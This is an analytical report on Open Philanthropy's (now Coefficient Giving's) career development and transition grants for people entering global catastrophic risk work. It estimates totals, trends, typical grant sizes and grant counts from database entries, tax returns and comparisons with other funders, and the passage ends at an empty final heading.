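# Open Philanthropy's career development and transition funding: how many grants, how large, and how the volume changed

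## What the program funds and what its public records leave out

Career development and transition funding is a grant program for individuals who want to enter, or prepare for, careers that reduce global catastrophic risks. These are risks of severe or irreversible harm to people worldwide, such as an engineered pandemic or a disaster caused by advanced AI. Recipients might spend the money on a master's degree, an unpaid internship or a few months of self-study. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder in San Francisco, runs the program. The funder grew out of a 2011 partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, and was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

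Open Philanthropy discloses the program's spending in lump sums that each cover many people. It doesn't state the number of grants or their typical or maximum size. Anyone who wants those numbers has to work them out from its public grants database, which gives the title, recipient, focus area, amount and date of each listed grant. The database is easy to misread without some knowledge of the program's history and how Open Philanthropy publishes its grants.

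### Who can apply and what a grant pays for

As of July 2026, Coefficient Giving's program page, *Career development and transition funding*, lists the program as open to people in any country and at any career stage, whether they already work on global catastrophic risks or want to move into the field. The funder is most interested in careers related to AI and biological risks, but it does not limit the program to them.

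Eligible activities include graduate study, postdocs, unpaid internships, independent study, professional certifications, online courses, and periods of career exploration. The sample applicants on the page include a software engineer who wants three months to earn information security certifications and another applicant who wants to go through law school. The law school grant would probably cost many times as much as the certification grant, so few grants are likely to be close to the program-wide average.

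The program's support can be divided into degree funding and transition grants. Degree funding covers tuition, living costs or both for a master's, doctoral, law or other degree. A transition grant covers a limited period of self-study, an unpaid internship, career exploration or a similar activity outside a degree. Open Philanthropy wrote separate rules for changes to graduate study grants and to the program's other awards, so it presumably sorts its own files in much the same way, but the public entries do not show the split. A single grant can also cover both kinds of support. Alexandra Souly, whom Coefficient Giving presents as a past recipient, used one grant for a master's at University College London and a summer of extra study.

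Several of the program's rules affect the size of a grant. Each applicant submits an approximate budget of up to half a page, and the program page gives no fixed stipend, which suggests that amounts depend on each person's costs. The funder looks for candidates who cannot find enough funding elsewhere, or whose existing funding comes with restrictive duties such as teaching, and it may turn down a promising applicant who has equivalent support. A grant to a doctoral student may therefore be less than the full cost of a doctorate. Recipients must report other income during the grant period, and the funder may then change the amount or the timeframe.

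Applications are open until further notice. Coefficient Giving assesses them as they arrive and aims to answer within six weeks. It has no minimum or maximum number of awards and intends to fund every application above its bar. Anyone trying to count the grants therefore has no cohort size to start from.

### From early-career scholarships to a general program

The program began in 2020. The *Open Philanthropy* wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, dates the original program page to 31 August 2020. But Coefficient Giving now lists a grant that Cecil Abungu, a legal scholar, received in "early 2020" as one of the program's grants. Either the program's present name also covers some awards made before the open call, or the date is imprecise.

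The program was narrower at first. Open Philanthropy funded only early-career people, primarily for graduate study, and excluded anyone who qualified for its existing program on biosecurity careers. It also ran the program in rounds. Bastian Stern, the staff member who handled these grants, announced a deadline of 21 January 2022 for one round, extended it to 1 June 2022, and later reported that the deadline had been removed. Even before that, staff evaluated applications as they came in.

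Open Philanthropy ran a biosecurity program, *Biosecurity Scholarships*, in parallel. It paid successful graduate applicants' tuition and gave them a living and travel stipend. Others could get money for internships, summer laboratory research or an independent project. The program's last deadline was 11 October 2022.

In a single post, Open Philanthropy announced that it had renamed the early-career program, opened it to people later in their careers and folded the biosecurity scholarships into it. Late 2023 is the best estimate for all three changes, because the post must have come after the last scholarship round, and Julian Hazell (2023), in *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See*, linked to it on 19 December 2023 as an account of "recent updates". The post also added internships, self-study and other activities to the official list, but said that Open Philanthropy had already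 been making such grants and expected graduate study to remain a large fraction of the total. The new wording is therefore not evidence that short transition grants began in 2023.

Changes since then have been smaller. In the 2025 version of its program page, Open Philanthropy allowed 500 words each for the proposal and the personal statement; the limit is now 250. The page no longer includes an example about journalism school, and it now mentions a duty to report other income.

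In the most recent change, Coefficient Giving announced in May 2026 that "for the next several weeks" it would evaluate applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, a UK organization that also makes career grants. Coefficient Giving kept the final decision. The notice was still up in July, with no mention of an extension or an end, and it is unclear whether the joint review has since stopped. By November 2026, the page for BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* did not mention the arrangement.

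BlueDot reports 84 awards so far, within a stated range of $20,000 to $200,000. Coefficient Giving does not publish figures of this kind, and BlueDot's figures are a poor substitute for them because BlueDot generally declines to pay for a master's or a PhD, expects a full-time commitment and sends requests under $20,000 to a different scheme.

### How a grant reaches the database

Under the procedure Open Philanthropy described before its change of name, staff first decided whether to publish an approved grant at all. If so, the communications team drafted a description, and the staff member responsible for the grant reviewed and approved it. That staff member could also send the draft to the recipient for corrections. The page then went up, unless the recipient asked for a delay or the team had a backlog.

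The current rules, in Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, are broadly similar. Grants typically appear in the database within a few months of being made, so the most recent months are always incomplete. An apparent fall at the end of the series may reflect only grants that have not yet been published.

Open Philanthropy publishes the "vast majority" of its grants and withholds others, mainly where disclosure could endanger a recipient, invade their privacy or undermine the work. It gave the example of recipients in countries whose governments have targeted people who run charitable projects. It is unknown how often Open Philanthropy withholds grants to individuals in the career program. The program accepts applicants from any country, so the problem could arise, but including an unnamed person's grant in a combined total reveals very little about them, which may remove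 much of the reason for secrecy.

The main obstacle is that Open Philanthropy often publishes many grants to individuals as a single entry, with one amount for all of them. A typical entry is *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future*, which has one award date, February 2021, and one amount for support "over two years", but does not give the number of recipients. According to a footnote, the amount is an estimate, because future tuition and exchange rates were uncertain, and it might change as costs became final.

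The totals in pooled entries can also change after publication. Good Ventures lists many of the same grants on its own website, where its *Support for Career Development and Transitions* preserves the October 2024 version of one entry. Open Philanthropy's *Support for Career Development and Transitions* is the November version. Both cover grants from 2022 to 2024, but the total rose by about a third between them, from $5.0 million to $6.8 million. Adding the two totals would count most of the money twice. The $1.7 million increase may include older grants that staff added in one batch, so it doesn't show how much the funder awarded that month. Good Ventures also once reduced the total for a related scheme by $700 after a recipient returned that amount.

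In 2023 Open Philanthropy also stopped naming individuals on most grant pages and deleted names from some older ones. Readers could have used those names to count the recipients on pooled pages that listed them. Archived copies from before the edits might still allow this for the early years.

The second decision ended written summaries for new grants. From 2012 to mid-2025, most grants had a page with a short description, and Coefficient Giving has kept those pages online. The title and amount of an ordinary grant, such as one to a university, convey most of what an outsider needs. Losing the summaries matters more for pooled entries, because staff used them to note which years the total covered, when they had last updated it and whether it was an estimate.

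### One entry is not one grant

The number of entries is therefore a poor guide to the number of grants, which is itself an imperfect guide to the number of people funded. Abungu, for example, received one grant to move from constitutional law into AI governance research and a later one for a PhD at Cambridge, so he counts as two grants but one recipient. If a pooled entry had covered his grants, he might not have appeared in either count.

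Career development support now belongs to Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* fund, whose page lists "250+ grants made" and "$400+ million given". Coefficient Giving does not say there whether the 250 figure counts database entries or separate awards, with each person in a pooled entry counted once.

Dividing the two figures gives about $1.6 million per grant, which is rough because both inputs are minimums. That is far more than one person would need for three months of self-study, so the average is consistent with counting a large group of individuals as one entry. This is weak evidence, because the fund also supports organizations, and large grants to them would raise the average under either counting method. In 2025, for example, Open Philanthropy recommended $2.7 million to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, for marketing alone. The site still seems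 more likely to count entries than people, partly because it can tally the rows of its own database with no extra work. But this is a guess, so the number of grants is not a reliable count of people funded.

Knowing whether the 250 are entries or separate awards would still not show how many people the career program funded. If they are entries, each could cover an unknown number of individuals. If they are separate awards, they include universities, research groups and charities as well as the program's recipients, so the figure is at most a loose upper limit.

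### The narrow total and the wide total

The program's spending can reasonably be totaled in two ways because the program changed over time. The narrow total counts only the general program's entries, which were titled first as early-career funding and later as career development and transition funding. The wide total adds the separate biosecurity scholarships that the program later absorbed. These include Good Ventures' *Early-Career Funding for Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, an entry for 2019–2020 whose amount staff revised as late as July 2023.

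The narrow total is what this program has spent, but it is a bad basis for comparing years. Before the merger, a student who wanted to work on pandemic prevention had to apply to the scholarships, and that money was recorded under a different title and focus area. After the merger, the same student's grant is counted in the general program. Spending under the narrow definition could therefore rise even if the funder's grantmaking did not change.

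The wide total avoids that artificial jump but includes some money from before the general program existed. It also has a gap, because biosecurity candidates had no dedicated round to apply to for roughly a year between the last scholarship deadline and the merger. A dip in 2023 might reflect only this gap. But the pooled entry for 2022–2024 covers the whole period, so neither total can isolate the effect of the merger.

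Both totals exclude several other programs for individuals. The undergraduate scholarships had their own application and paid for first degrees, mostly at leading British and American universities. Stern expected at the outset to make only "a handful" of awards. The University Organizer Fellowship supports the work of running student groups, whereas the career program funds preparation for work. Open Philanthropy's Century Fellowship was a two-year program for early-career people starting ambitious projects, and it closed to applicants on 14 September 2023. Some of its fellows may well have resembled career program recipients, but they were selected separately.

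The wide total excludes an earlier scheme for people exploring careers in AI policy, for which Good Ventures records $594,240. I left it out because it had its own call for applications and was not part of the 2023 merger. Its purpose was close to that of a transition grant, though, and on purpose alone it would belong in the total as much as the biosecurity scholarships do. Someone who cares more about what the money was for than about which program paid it could reasonably add it back.

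## Adding up the money and tracing it over time

By June 2025 Open Philanthropy had reported about $14.1 million for the program under the narrow definition and about $21.1 million under the wide one. The totals are calculated from the individual published amounts in the table.

| Entry | Award date | Period covered | Amount | Date of version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-career funding (2021) | February 2021 | Two years | $1,766,373 | 2025 |
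| Early-career funding (2022) | February 2022 | Two years | $4,830,145 | November 2025 |
| Career development and transitions | Blank | Grants from 2022–2025 | $7,486,651 | June 2025 |
| **Narrow total** | | | **$14,083,169** | |
| Biosecurity (2018) | May 2018 | Three years | $570,000 | 2025 |
| Biosecurity (2019–2020) | Not known | Grants from 2019–2020 | $1,357,237 | July 2023 |
| Biosecurity (2021) | January 2021 | Not stated | $2,266,728 | February 2025 |
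| Biosecurity (2022) | January 2022 | Not stated | $2,426,491 | November 2025 |
| Biosecurity (2023) | November 2022 | Not stated | $352,312 | November 2025 |
| **Wide total** | | | **$21,055,937** | |

The last known total dates from June 2025. Coefficient Giving was still taking applications in July 2026 but gave no spending figure on its program page, so both sums leave out at least a year of grants.

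### Doubts about the narrow total

Two of the three narrow entries include money from 2022, so a few grants could be counted twice. The 2022–2025 entry is unlikely to contain every grant in the February 2022 entry; if it did, the true narrow total would be only $9.3 million. In October 2024, when the longer entry ran only to 2024, Open Philanthropy put it at $5,041,645, about $211,000 more than the February 2022 entry. If the overlap were complete, everyone else funded over almost three years would have shared about $211,000, even though Open Philanthropy was running an open call and widening eligibility during that time. Open Philanthropy also still listed the February 2022 entry separately in November 2025.

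Revisions to the February 2022 entry matter much less because the highest and lowest figures are only 2% apart. Open Philanthropy listed $4,877,344 in April 2024 and later reduced the amount to $4,830,145, while Good Ventures lists $4,783,000 in an undated version.

Another entry, for $719,034, has no known award date, but it was online by April 2024. Open Philanthropy described it as support for early-career people pursuing work and study related to effective altruism. The description refers to reducing global catastrophic risks, whereas the 2021 and 2022 early-career entries refer to improving the long-run future. Staff therefore probably wrote the description after February 2022, although the grants could be older.

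The narrow total excludes this entry because its description, unlike those of the other three, doesn't mention an open call. Open Philanthropy had also supported effective altruism students outside the program before, with $49,676 recorded in an entry from September 2019. Including the $719,034 would raise the narrow total by about 5%, to $14.8 million.

### The two biosecurity figures for 2022

Good Ventures has two biosecurity pages dated January 2022. *Open Philanthropy Biosecurity Scholarships (2022)* lists $2,426,491, and *Early-Career Funding for GCBRs* (global catastrophic biological risks) lists $985,926. If these were separate sets of grants, the wide total would be $22.0 million.

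They are almost certainly two versions of one entry. Open Philanthropy displayed a box of related grants next to its February 2022 early-career entry, and the box lists the $985,926 under the title that Good Ventures uses for the larger amount. The two descriptions are also nearly identical. Most likely, staff started with $985,926 and raised the figure as they made or published more awards, and Good Ventures kept its old page after creating a new one. Open Philanthropy's own page showed the larger figure by May 2024.

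Open Philanthropy's November 2025 list is some evidence for this, because its only biosecurity entry for 2022 is the larger one. But a separate older entry might not have appeared there anyway, since every row has "Scholarship (Various)" as the organization and some older biosecurity entries used a different organization name.

The box of related grants still showed the smaller amount in 2025, at least several months after the main page had changed, so amounts in these boxes can be out of date. For 2019–2020, Open Philanthropy listed $1,402,330 in a similar box. The wide total instead uses Good Ventures' figure of $1,357,237, because it has a known revision date. For 2021, it uses Good Ventures' figure of $2,266,728, updated in February 2025, rather than Open Philanthropy's May 2024 figure of $2,144,789. Using the other figure in both cases would lower the wide total by a trivial amount,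 about $77,000.

The 2018 amount needs no adjustment. Open Philanthropy added $55,000 to that award in October 2018, but the $570,000 already includes it.

Good Ventures lists one more biosecurity entry, $520,252 for early-career people, that might belong in the wide total. It shows no award date but was online by November 2024. Open Philanthropy assigned it to its work on building the global catastrophic risk community, not to biosecurity. The entry could cover people who applied between the last scholarship deadline and the merger, but this is a guess. Including it would bring the wide total to $21.6 million.

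### Revisions to the 2022–2025 entry

The largest entry has at least five versions. The order of the two November versions is an assumption.

| Version | Total | Change from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $5,041,645 | |
| November 2024 (Good Ventures) | $6,412,496 | +$1,370,851 |
| November 2024 (Open Philanthropy) | $6,759,767 | +$347,271 |
| April 2025 | $6,725,013 | −$34,754 |
| June 2025 | $7,486,651 | +$761,638 |

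Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy both labeled their versions November 2024, but the totals differ by almost $350,000. Staff may have revised the entry twice that month, and Good Ventures may have copied only the first revision. The April 2025 total is very close to the higher figure, which suggests that the higher one came later.

These changes include new grants, late-published grants, and corrections to amounts already in the total. New and late-published grants can only raise the total, so the small drop before April 2025 must reflect corrections. Staff must have cut at least $34,754 from existing grants, and more if they added any grants at the same time.

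From October 2024 to June 2025, the total rose by $2.4 million, equivalent to $3.7 million a year. From the November version, which had a higher total, to June, the rise was $0.7 million, or about $1.2 million a year. Because starting one month later cuts the estimated annual rate by two-thirds, these differences can't be used to measure how fast Open Philanthropy was making grants.

### Spending by year

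Award dates are only a rough guide to when Open Philanthropy made the grants. According to Coefficient Giving, Cecil Abungu received his second grant in late 2021, but no narrow entry has an award date between February 2021 and February 2022. If a narrow entry includhis grant, its date is off by months. The 2022 biosecurity entry also kept its January 2022 date after growing to about two and a half times its original size.

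The biosecurity entry titled "2023" has an award date of November 2022. That fits the last scholarship round, in which Open Philanthropy planned to answer applicants by 22 November. This report therefore counts the money toward 2022, even if recipients spent most of it the following year.

The next table gives calculated estimates in millions of dollars. All three columns assume that Open Philanthropy awarded the money in the 2022–2025 entry at a constant rate from January 2022 to June 2025, or $2.1 million a year. The middle column also assumes that recipients got half of each award in the year of the award and half the next year.

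| Year | Narrow, by award date | Narrow, spread over two years | Wide, by award date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| 2022 | 7.0 | 4.4 | 9.7 |
| 2023 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| 2024 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Spending counted by award date peaks sharply in 2022. When each grant is spread over two years, spending is about the same in 2022 and 2023 and then falls by half. The award-date figures for 2023 and 2024 are identical only because of the constant-rate assumption, and actual awards could have risen or fallen between those years.

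Dropping that assumption makes the decline smaller but does not remove it. If all $7.5 million in the 2022–2025 entry had gone out after 2022, the average from January 2023 to June 2025 would be $3.0 million a year, compared with $4.8 million in 2022 from the February 2022 entry alone. The actual average was lower because the 2022–2025 entry includes some grants from 2022. One later year could still have matched 2022, but only if it accounted for about two-thirds of the 2022–2025 entry.

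The evidence for a decline is weakest at the February 2022 entry, because some of its grants may date from 2021. Averaging the two early-career entries over 2021 and 2022 gives $3.3 million a year, only slightly more than the later average of $3.0 million. Another $760,000 in unpublished grants would erase the difference, and Open Philanthropy added about that much to the total between April and June 2025. This is the case least favorable to a decline. If the 2022–2025 money was spread evenly over the period, the averages are $4.4 million before and $2.1 million after.

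The wide total is much better evidence. It averages $5.8 million a year over 2021 and 2022, even if none of the 2022–2025 entry is assigned to 2022. The later average is again at most $3.0 million, or $3.2 million if the undated $520,252 also falls in that period. Missing grants would have to total about $7 million to close the gap, almost as much as the whole 2022–2025 entry. The merger cannot explain the fall, because the wide total includes grants to biosecurity applicants both before and after the merger. Published spending on this kind of support therefore very probably fell after 2022 and stayed lower on average until mid-2025, though it may have recovered since.

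### The program's share of its team's budget

The program was a small part of a fast-growing budget. Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's team for building the longtermist and effective altruism communities, reported on the EA Forum in March 2022 that the team had committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021. It had already committed more than $65 million in 2022, although important details of some of those grants were still undecided.

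The February 2021 entry was about 3% of the team's commitments for 2021. The February 2022 entry was at most 7% of the $65 million, and probably a smaller share of the full year's commitments, because the team had nine months left to make grants. These percentages use only the narrow entries. Some of the biosecurity money came from outside Zabel's team, since Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who handled the 2021 biosecurity entry, was not one of its four members.

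The program's February 2022 entry is 2.7 times the size of the one from a year earlier. This early growth looks less remarkable given that the whole team's commitments also grew 2.3 times between 2020 and 2021.

Zabel also explained why the team was willing to spend more on individuals. She had come to see the time of people committed to longtermist work as scarcer than money. Scholarships used money to make certain careers more accessible and needed little of that time. She thought such spending achieved less per dollar than many other kinds of outreach, but could achieve more per hour of work. She also warned that the amount of money a team moves can be a misleading measure of its impact, so a fall in spending does not by itself show that the program became less useful.

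In the same post, Zabel hoped that her team could double its giving several more times, but the career program's published spending fell. Her argument for paying more to save time depended on money being plentiful, so a tighter budget is one possible reason for the fall. Fewer strong applicants or a higher bar for funding could also explain it. The grant entries do not include the number of applications or the acceptance rate, which would help distinguish these explanations.

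## Finding the size of an individual grant

Coefficient Giving does not publish a typical, minimum or maximum amount for these grants. Later entries that pool grants together, such as Open Philanthropy's for 2022–2024, do not include the number of recipients. The best evidence comes from two older entries that do include it and from a tax return that lists payments to individuals.

### Two entries from 2018

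In Open Philanthropy's 2018 biosecurity entry, five people shared about $570,000 over three years. That is $114,000 each, or $38,000 per person per year.

Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships*, a copy of another 2018 entry, records about $159,000 over two years for two AI researchers' tuition, fees, living expenses and travel during their degrees. That is about $79,500 each, or just under $40,000 a year.

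The two annual figures are close, but this may be partly coincidence. The biosecurity group was a mix of interns, master's students and PhD students, so perhaps nobody in it received close to the $114,000 average. If one of the five was an intern who received $10,000, the other four averaged $140,000.

The 2018 averages are more useful for estimating multi-year degree grants than for estimating a typical grant from the later, general program. Both entries predate that program, they cover only seven people between them, and most of the money probably went toward degrees. Someone who wants three months of self-study has no tuition to pay and needs living expenses for a much shorter time.

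### Payments to individuals in a tax return

American private foundations have to list their grants in a public tax return. Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF* for the year to June 2023 includes 35 payments labeled "Long-Term Future Scholarship Program". These are almost certainly grants from the career program, because the program's early entries had "Improving the Long-Term Future" in their titles, and one of the 35 payments went to Robi Rahman, whom Coefficient Giving presents as a past recipient.

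The foundation divides the payments into educational and research scholarships. Open Philanthropy uses "educational" for graduate study and "research" for the program's other awards, so the two categories correspond closely to degree funding and transition grants. The smallest and largest amounts in the table below are published figures, and the others are calculated from the list.

| | Research scholarships (transition) | Educational scholarships (degree) |
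|---|---|---|
| Number of payments | 27 | 8 |
| Smallest | $1,600 | $2,391 |
| Median | $20,159 | $22,132 |
| Mean | $29,116 | $24,798 |
| Largest | $114,050 | $61,466 |

The middle half of the research payments runs from $10,500 to about $38,400. The mean is well above the median because the two largest payments make up 27% of the money. The largest was $114,050, the same amount that three other people each received under a separate "Technology Policy Fellowship" label, so it may be a standard fellowship stipend rather than an ordinary career grant. Without it, the mean falls to about $25,800.

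These figures are payments made in one tax year, and a grant can span several. For a short transition grant, the year's payments are usually close to the full amount, although a grant that straddled the start or end of the tax year would look smaller than it was. The difference matters a lot for degrees, because Open Philanthropy pays at least some students in installments (its rules mention "remaining stipend payments"). This is probably why the degree payments look no larger than the transition payments. The missing installments can't be added back, because the foundation lists amounts approved for future payment only for organizations.

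Some of the program's grants also lack the label. Alexandra Souly, another recipient Coefficient Giving profiles, received $37,432 as an "educational scholarship" with no program name. One other person received two educational payments that year, $13,932 with the label and $17,469 without it.

The 55 educational payments without a program name have a median of $34,000. Some belong to the career program, but others may be undergraduate scholarships. Another 26, labeled "Global Risk Research Program", have a median of about $49,900. These could be the biosecurity scholarships, since two people paid under that label also received scholarships connected with a review of the Biological Weapons Convention, but that is a guess. Because both groups may include payments from other programs, neither can be used to set a range for degree funding. They suggest, though, that a full year of study often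 costs more than the $22,132 median in the table.

The return may also omit some grants. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page, Good Ventures Foundation is among the most common payers, but donor-advised funds and other bodies also pay grants. Anyone who wants a larger sample can start with ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* page, which lists a return for the year to June 2024.

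### Why amounts vary so much

The four recipients whom Coefficient Giving profiles illustrate the main reasons for the spread.

Rahman's grant is the smallest with a known amount. He received $4,000 in the year to June 2023 for four months of part-time self-study and internships while he finished a master's degree in data science at Harvard. If that payment was the whole grant, it came to $1,000 a month. It did not need to replace a full-time salary or pay for the degree.

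Souly left a software engineering job at Microsoft for her master's and summer of study. Her $37,432 is therefore a reasonable figure for a one-year master's, but it may be incomplete because Open Philanthropy could have paid for the summer in the previous tax year.

Bryce Cai received a grant to spend three to six months moving into technical AI safety research. It covered his living expenses and a week-long visit to Constellation, an AI safety research center. Coefficient Giving doesn't give the amount, but six months could have cost twice as much as three.

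Cecil Abungu's first grant paid for a year of research split between two institutions, while his PhD grant covers a much longer period. Good Ventures Foundation paid him $115,000 in the year to June 2023, but an estimate for this program should exclude that payment because it may have supported other work. The foundation names no program for it and calls it a research scholarship, whereas a PhD grant would normally be an educational one.

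### How other income reduces a grant

A recipient can end up with less than the original award. Open Philanthropy gave the example of a $30,000 grant for six months of full-time self-study, or $5,000 a month. The example was meant to explain its rules, so the amount isn't necessarily typical, but staff presumably chose a figure they thought realistic.

In the example, the recipient takes a part-time job for 20 hours a week during the last two months. That removes half of the study time in each month, or one month in total. The recipient can make up the time by studying for a seventh month at no extra cost to the funder, or stop after six months and return $5,000.

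Under the other rules for transition grants, someone who takes a full-time job early returns the money for the remaining time. Someone who joins a paid program normally pauses the grant and finishes it later, with no increase in funding. Cai took an internship during his grant, and it led to a full-time job. Whether he had to pause the grant or return any money is not public.

Students have to report any other award above $1,000 for tuition or living expenses, including income from teaching or research assistant positions. By default they can't accept two awards for the same costs, though Open Philanthropy makes exceptions when the other funder intends to supplement its grant. A student who leaves a degree early returns a proportional share where the university allows it. Such repayments might explain part of the small drop in the 2022–2025 pooled total before April 2025.

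### Comparison with the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund, a separate grantmaker, publishes the amount and length of many of its awards to individuals. *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, lists awards from the second half of 2021, several of which resemble transition grants. The monthly rates below are calculated from the amounts and lengths.

| Funder and activity | Amount | Length | Per month |
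|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy: part-time study and internships (Rahman) | $4,000 | 4 months | $1,000 |
| Open Philanthropy: full-time self-study (example only) | $30,000 | 6 months | $5,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund: AI project by a recent graduate | $4,800 | 3 months | $1,600 |
| Long-Term Future Fund: AI safety research after a master's | $19,020 | 10 months | $1,902 |
| Long-Term Future Fund: research apprenticeship | $45,000 | 9 months | $5,000 |
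| Long-Term Future Fund: independent study and special projects | $60,000 | 6 months | $10,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund: research by an established AI safety researcher | $90,000 | 6 months | $15,000 |

A private donor paid for the $60,000 award on the fund's recommendation. The apprenticeship's rate of $5,000 a month matches Open Philanthropy's example. The highest rates went to people with a substantial record, which suggests that experience can affect the size of a grant as much as its length does. Some people the career program accepts, such as senior engineers and professors, could plausibly need similar amounts.

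This check is useful but not fully independent, because Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, also worked for Open Philanthropy, and Good Ventures Foundation helped finance the fund. The awards are also five years old, and several paid more for research than for training.

One of the fund's awards provided $44,552 to support a small group, one of whom already had a three-month Open Philanthropy grant. A person's total support can therefore be larger than their grant from the career program.

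The fund's degree awards were larger. It gave $250,000 for four years of undergraduate study at the University of California San Diego and $90,000 to help a student finish a PhD at Columbia. The undergraduate award is a poor match for a program that mainly funds graduate study, but it shows how expensive an American degree can be when the grant covers tuition, housing and food.

### Plausible ranges and the largest known amount

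A plausible range for a transition grant is $10,000 to $40,000. Roughly the middle half of the labeled research payments fall in this range, which would pay for two to eight months at $5,000 a month. Part-time grants like Rahman's can be well below it. A one-year sabbatical for a professor, which Coefficient Giving lists as eligible, would probably exceed it.

A reasonable assumption for a grant covering a whole degree is $35,000 to $115,000. The lower end is close to Souly's payment for a one-year master's, and the upper end to the 2018 biosecurity average over three years. This range is much less certain, because the tax return shows single-year payments and the 2018 averages come from so few people. A grant that only tops up a doctoral stipend could be smaller, and a full American law degree or doctorate could cost far more.

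Both ranges fit a remark by an Open Philanthropy staff member that the team makes many grants under $100,000, much more so than the funder's other teams. The remark was not only about the career program, so it is weak evidence on its own, but 34 of the 35 labeled payments were also below $100,000.

The largest documented amount for one person is about $547,800 over four years, or $137,000 a year. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Scholarships* entry for 2019 lists it as support for a PhD at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Open Philanthropy updated the amount in January 2022 to include later funding for self-study and pandemic preparedness projects, but did not say how much that funding added. The award was a separate scholarship with no mention of an open call, so it is not in the narrow or wide total. Among payments with the program's label, the largest is the $114,050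 research scholarship. Neither figure is a program maximum, and one of the pooled entries could easily include a larger grant.

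## Estimating the number of grants and the share that pays for degrees

The $7.5 million that Open Philanthropy reported for 2022 to mid-2025 probably paid for about 140 to 190 grants. Degrees probably accounted for a quarter to a half of those grants, but at least half of the money. These figures are calculated from assumed averages. No official count of the program's awards, applications or acceptance rate appears to be public.

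### What fraction of grants fund degrees

Open Philanthropy's stated priority at first was graduate study, and it planned its calendar around students. Stern explained that prospective graduate students typically must accept their offers in mid-April, so a mid-March deadline would have left staff only about four weeks to process applications. Degrees therefore probably made up most of the early awards, although this is inferred from the stated priority and not from a count of grants.

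The best later evidence is a comment by Mathieu Putz, then a grantmaker on the Open Philanthropy team that runs the program. He wrote that most of its grants last less than a year, and that the main exception he could think of was PhD programs. The comment is most likely from 2024, because he used the name the program took in late 2023, and by June 2026 he had left Open Philanthropy, worked at the European AI Office and moved to another organization.

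Putz was describing the number of grants, not the share of money. If nine people each get $25,000 for a few months of study and one gets $225,000 for a PhD, 90% of the grants are short but half the money goes to the PhD. His comment also doesn't separate degree grants from others, and some degree grants may be among the short ones, since a one-year master's can have a grant period of nine or ten months.

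When Open Philanthropy widened the program in late 2023, it expected grants for graduate study to remain a large fraction of the total. If "most" grants are short and a "large fraction" still fund degrees, a reasonable estimate for the share funding degrees is a quarter to a half.

Good Ventures Foundation's tax return for the year to June 2023 is consistent with this but doesn't narrow it. Of the 35 payments with the program's label, eight (23%) were for degrees, and they made up 20% of the money. The true figures are probably higher, because Alexandra Souly's degree payment had no label. If all 55 unlabeled educational payments also belonged to the program, degrees would make up 70% of the payments and, assuming the average of those 55 payments equals their median, roughly the same share of the money. Some awards are paid in installments, so the number of payments is also an imperfect measure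 of the number of awards.

Coefficient Giving's own examples are weaker evidence, since staff chose them as illustrations. Two of the nine sample applicants on its program page want to take degrees, and two of the five grants to the four people it profiles paid for degrees (counting Souly's mixed grant as a degree grant).

### Dividing the total by an average

The simplest estimate of the number of grants is:

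number of grants = total money ÷ average grant

For the June 2025 total of $7,486,651, an average of $25,000 implies about 299 grants, $50,000 about 150, and $100,000 about 75.

Estimating the number of grants requires dividing the total by the mean grant size. Dividing by the median transition payment in the tax return, $20,159, gives 371 grants, which is too many because the median doesn't reflect how large the biggest grants are.

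A single average also combines grants for a few months of self-study with grants for PhDs, so it can give a badly wrong estimate of the number of grants. For example, the 2018 biosecurity entry's average of $114,000 per person would imply only 66 grants from 2022 to mid-2025, or about 19 a year, but the tax return has 27 labeled transition payments in one year. Some of those could belong to the separate February 2022 entry, so the comparison is inexact, but an average that high is very hard to believe for a program that makes so many small grants.

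### Separating degrees from transition grants

A better estimate uses one average for each type of grant. Let T be total money, s the fraction of grants that fund degrees, D the average degree grant and S the average transition grant. Then:

number of grants = T ÷ (sD + (1 − s)S)

degree share of money = sD ÷ (sD + (1 − s)S)

The expression in brackets is the average over all grants, weighted by how common each type is.

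The example below assumes D is $80,000 and S is $25,000. The value for S is fairly well supported. Labeled transition payments averaged about $25,800, excluding the largest one. The sample applicants who give a length want a median of five months, which would cost $25,000 at the $5,000 a month in Open Philanthropy's example.

The degree figure is much less certain. It is near the middle of the $35,000 to $115,000 range for a whole degree and close to the average for two AI researchers in 2018, but costs and the mix of courses may have changed since then.

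| Fraction of grants that fund degrees (assumed) | Average grant | Number of grants | Degree share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $30,500 | 245 | 26% |
| 25% | $38,750 | 193 | 52% |
| 50% | $52,500 | 143 | 76% |

In the middle row, three out of four grants are transition grants, but slightly more than half of the money pays for degrees. So Putz's comment is consistent with a program that spends mainly on graduate study.

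Setting S in the middle row to the full $30,000 from Open Philanthropy's self-study example lowers the estimated number of grants from 193 to 176 and the degree share from 52% to 47%. These changes are small compared with the other uncertainties.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from the middle row and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Values tried | Number of grants | Degree share of money |
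|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction that fund degrees | 10% to 50% | 245 to 143 | 26% to 76% |
| Average degree grant | $35,000 to $115,000 | 272 to 158 | 32% to 61% |
| Average transition grant | $20,000 to $35,000 | 214 to 162 | 57% to 43% |

The fraction of grants that pay for degrees and the average size of those grants each change the estimated number of grants by a factor of roughly 1.7. The fraction has by far the largest effect on the split of money. The average size of a transition grant matters least, mainly because the tax return constrains it more tightly.

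Combining the most extreme values gives a much wider range. The money would cover only 100 grants if degrees were half of all grants and both averages were at their highest, and 315 if degrees were a quarter and both averages were at their lowest. Reaching either end would take several errors in the same direction, so 140 to 190 is a better working estimate, but the total alone is not enough to estimate the number precisely.

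A count of degree grants for even one year would help more than further work on transition costs. Coefficient Giving could probably supply that count easily.

### Testing the estimate against other counts

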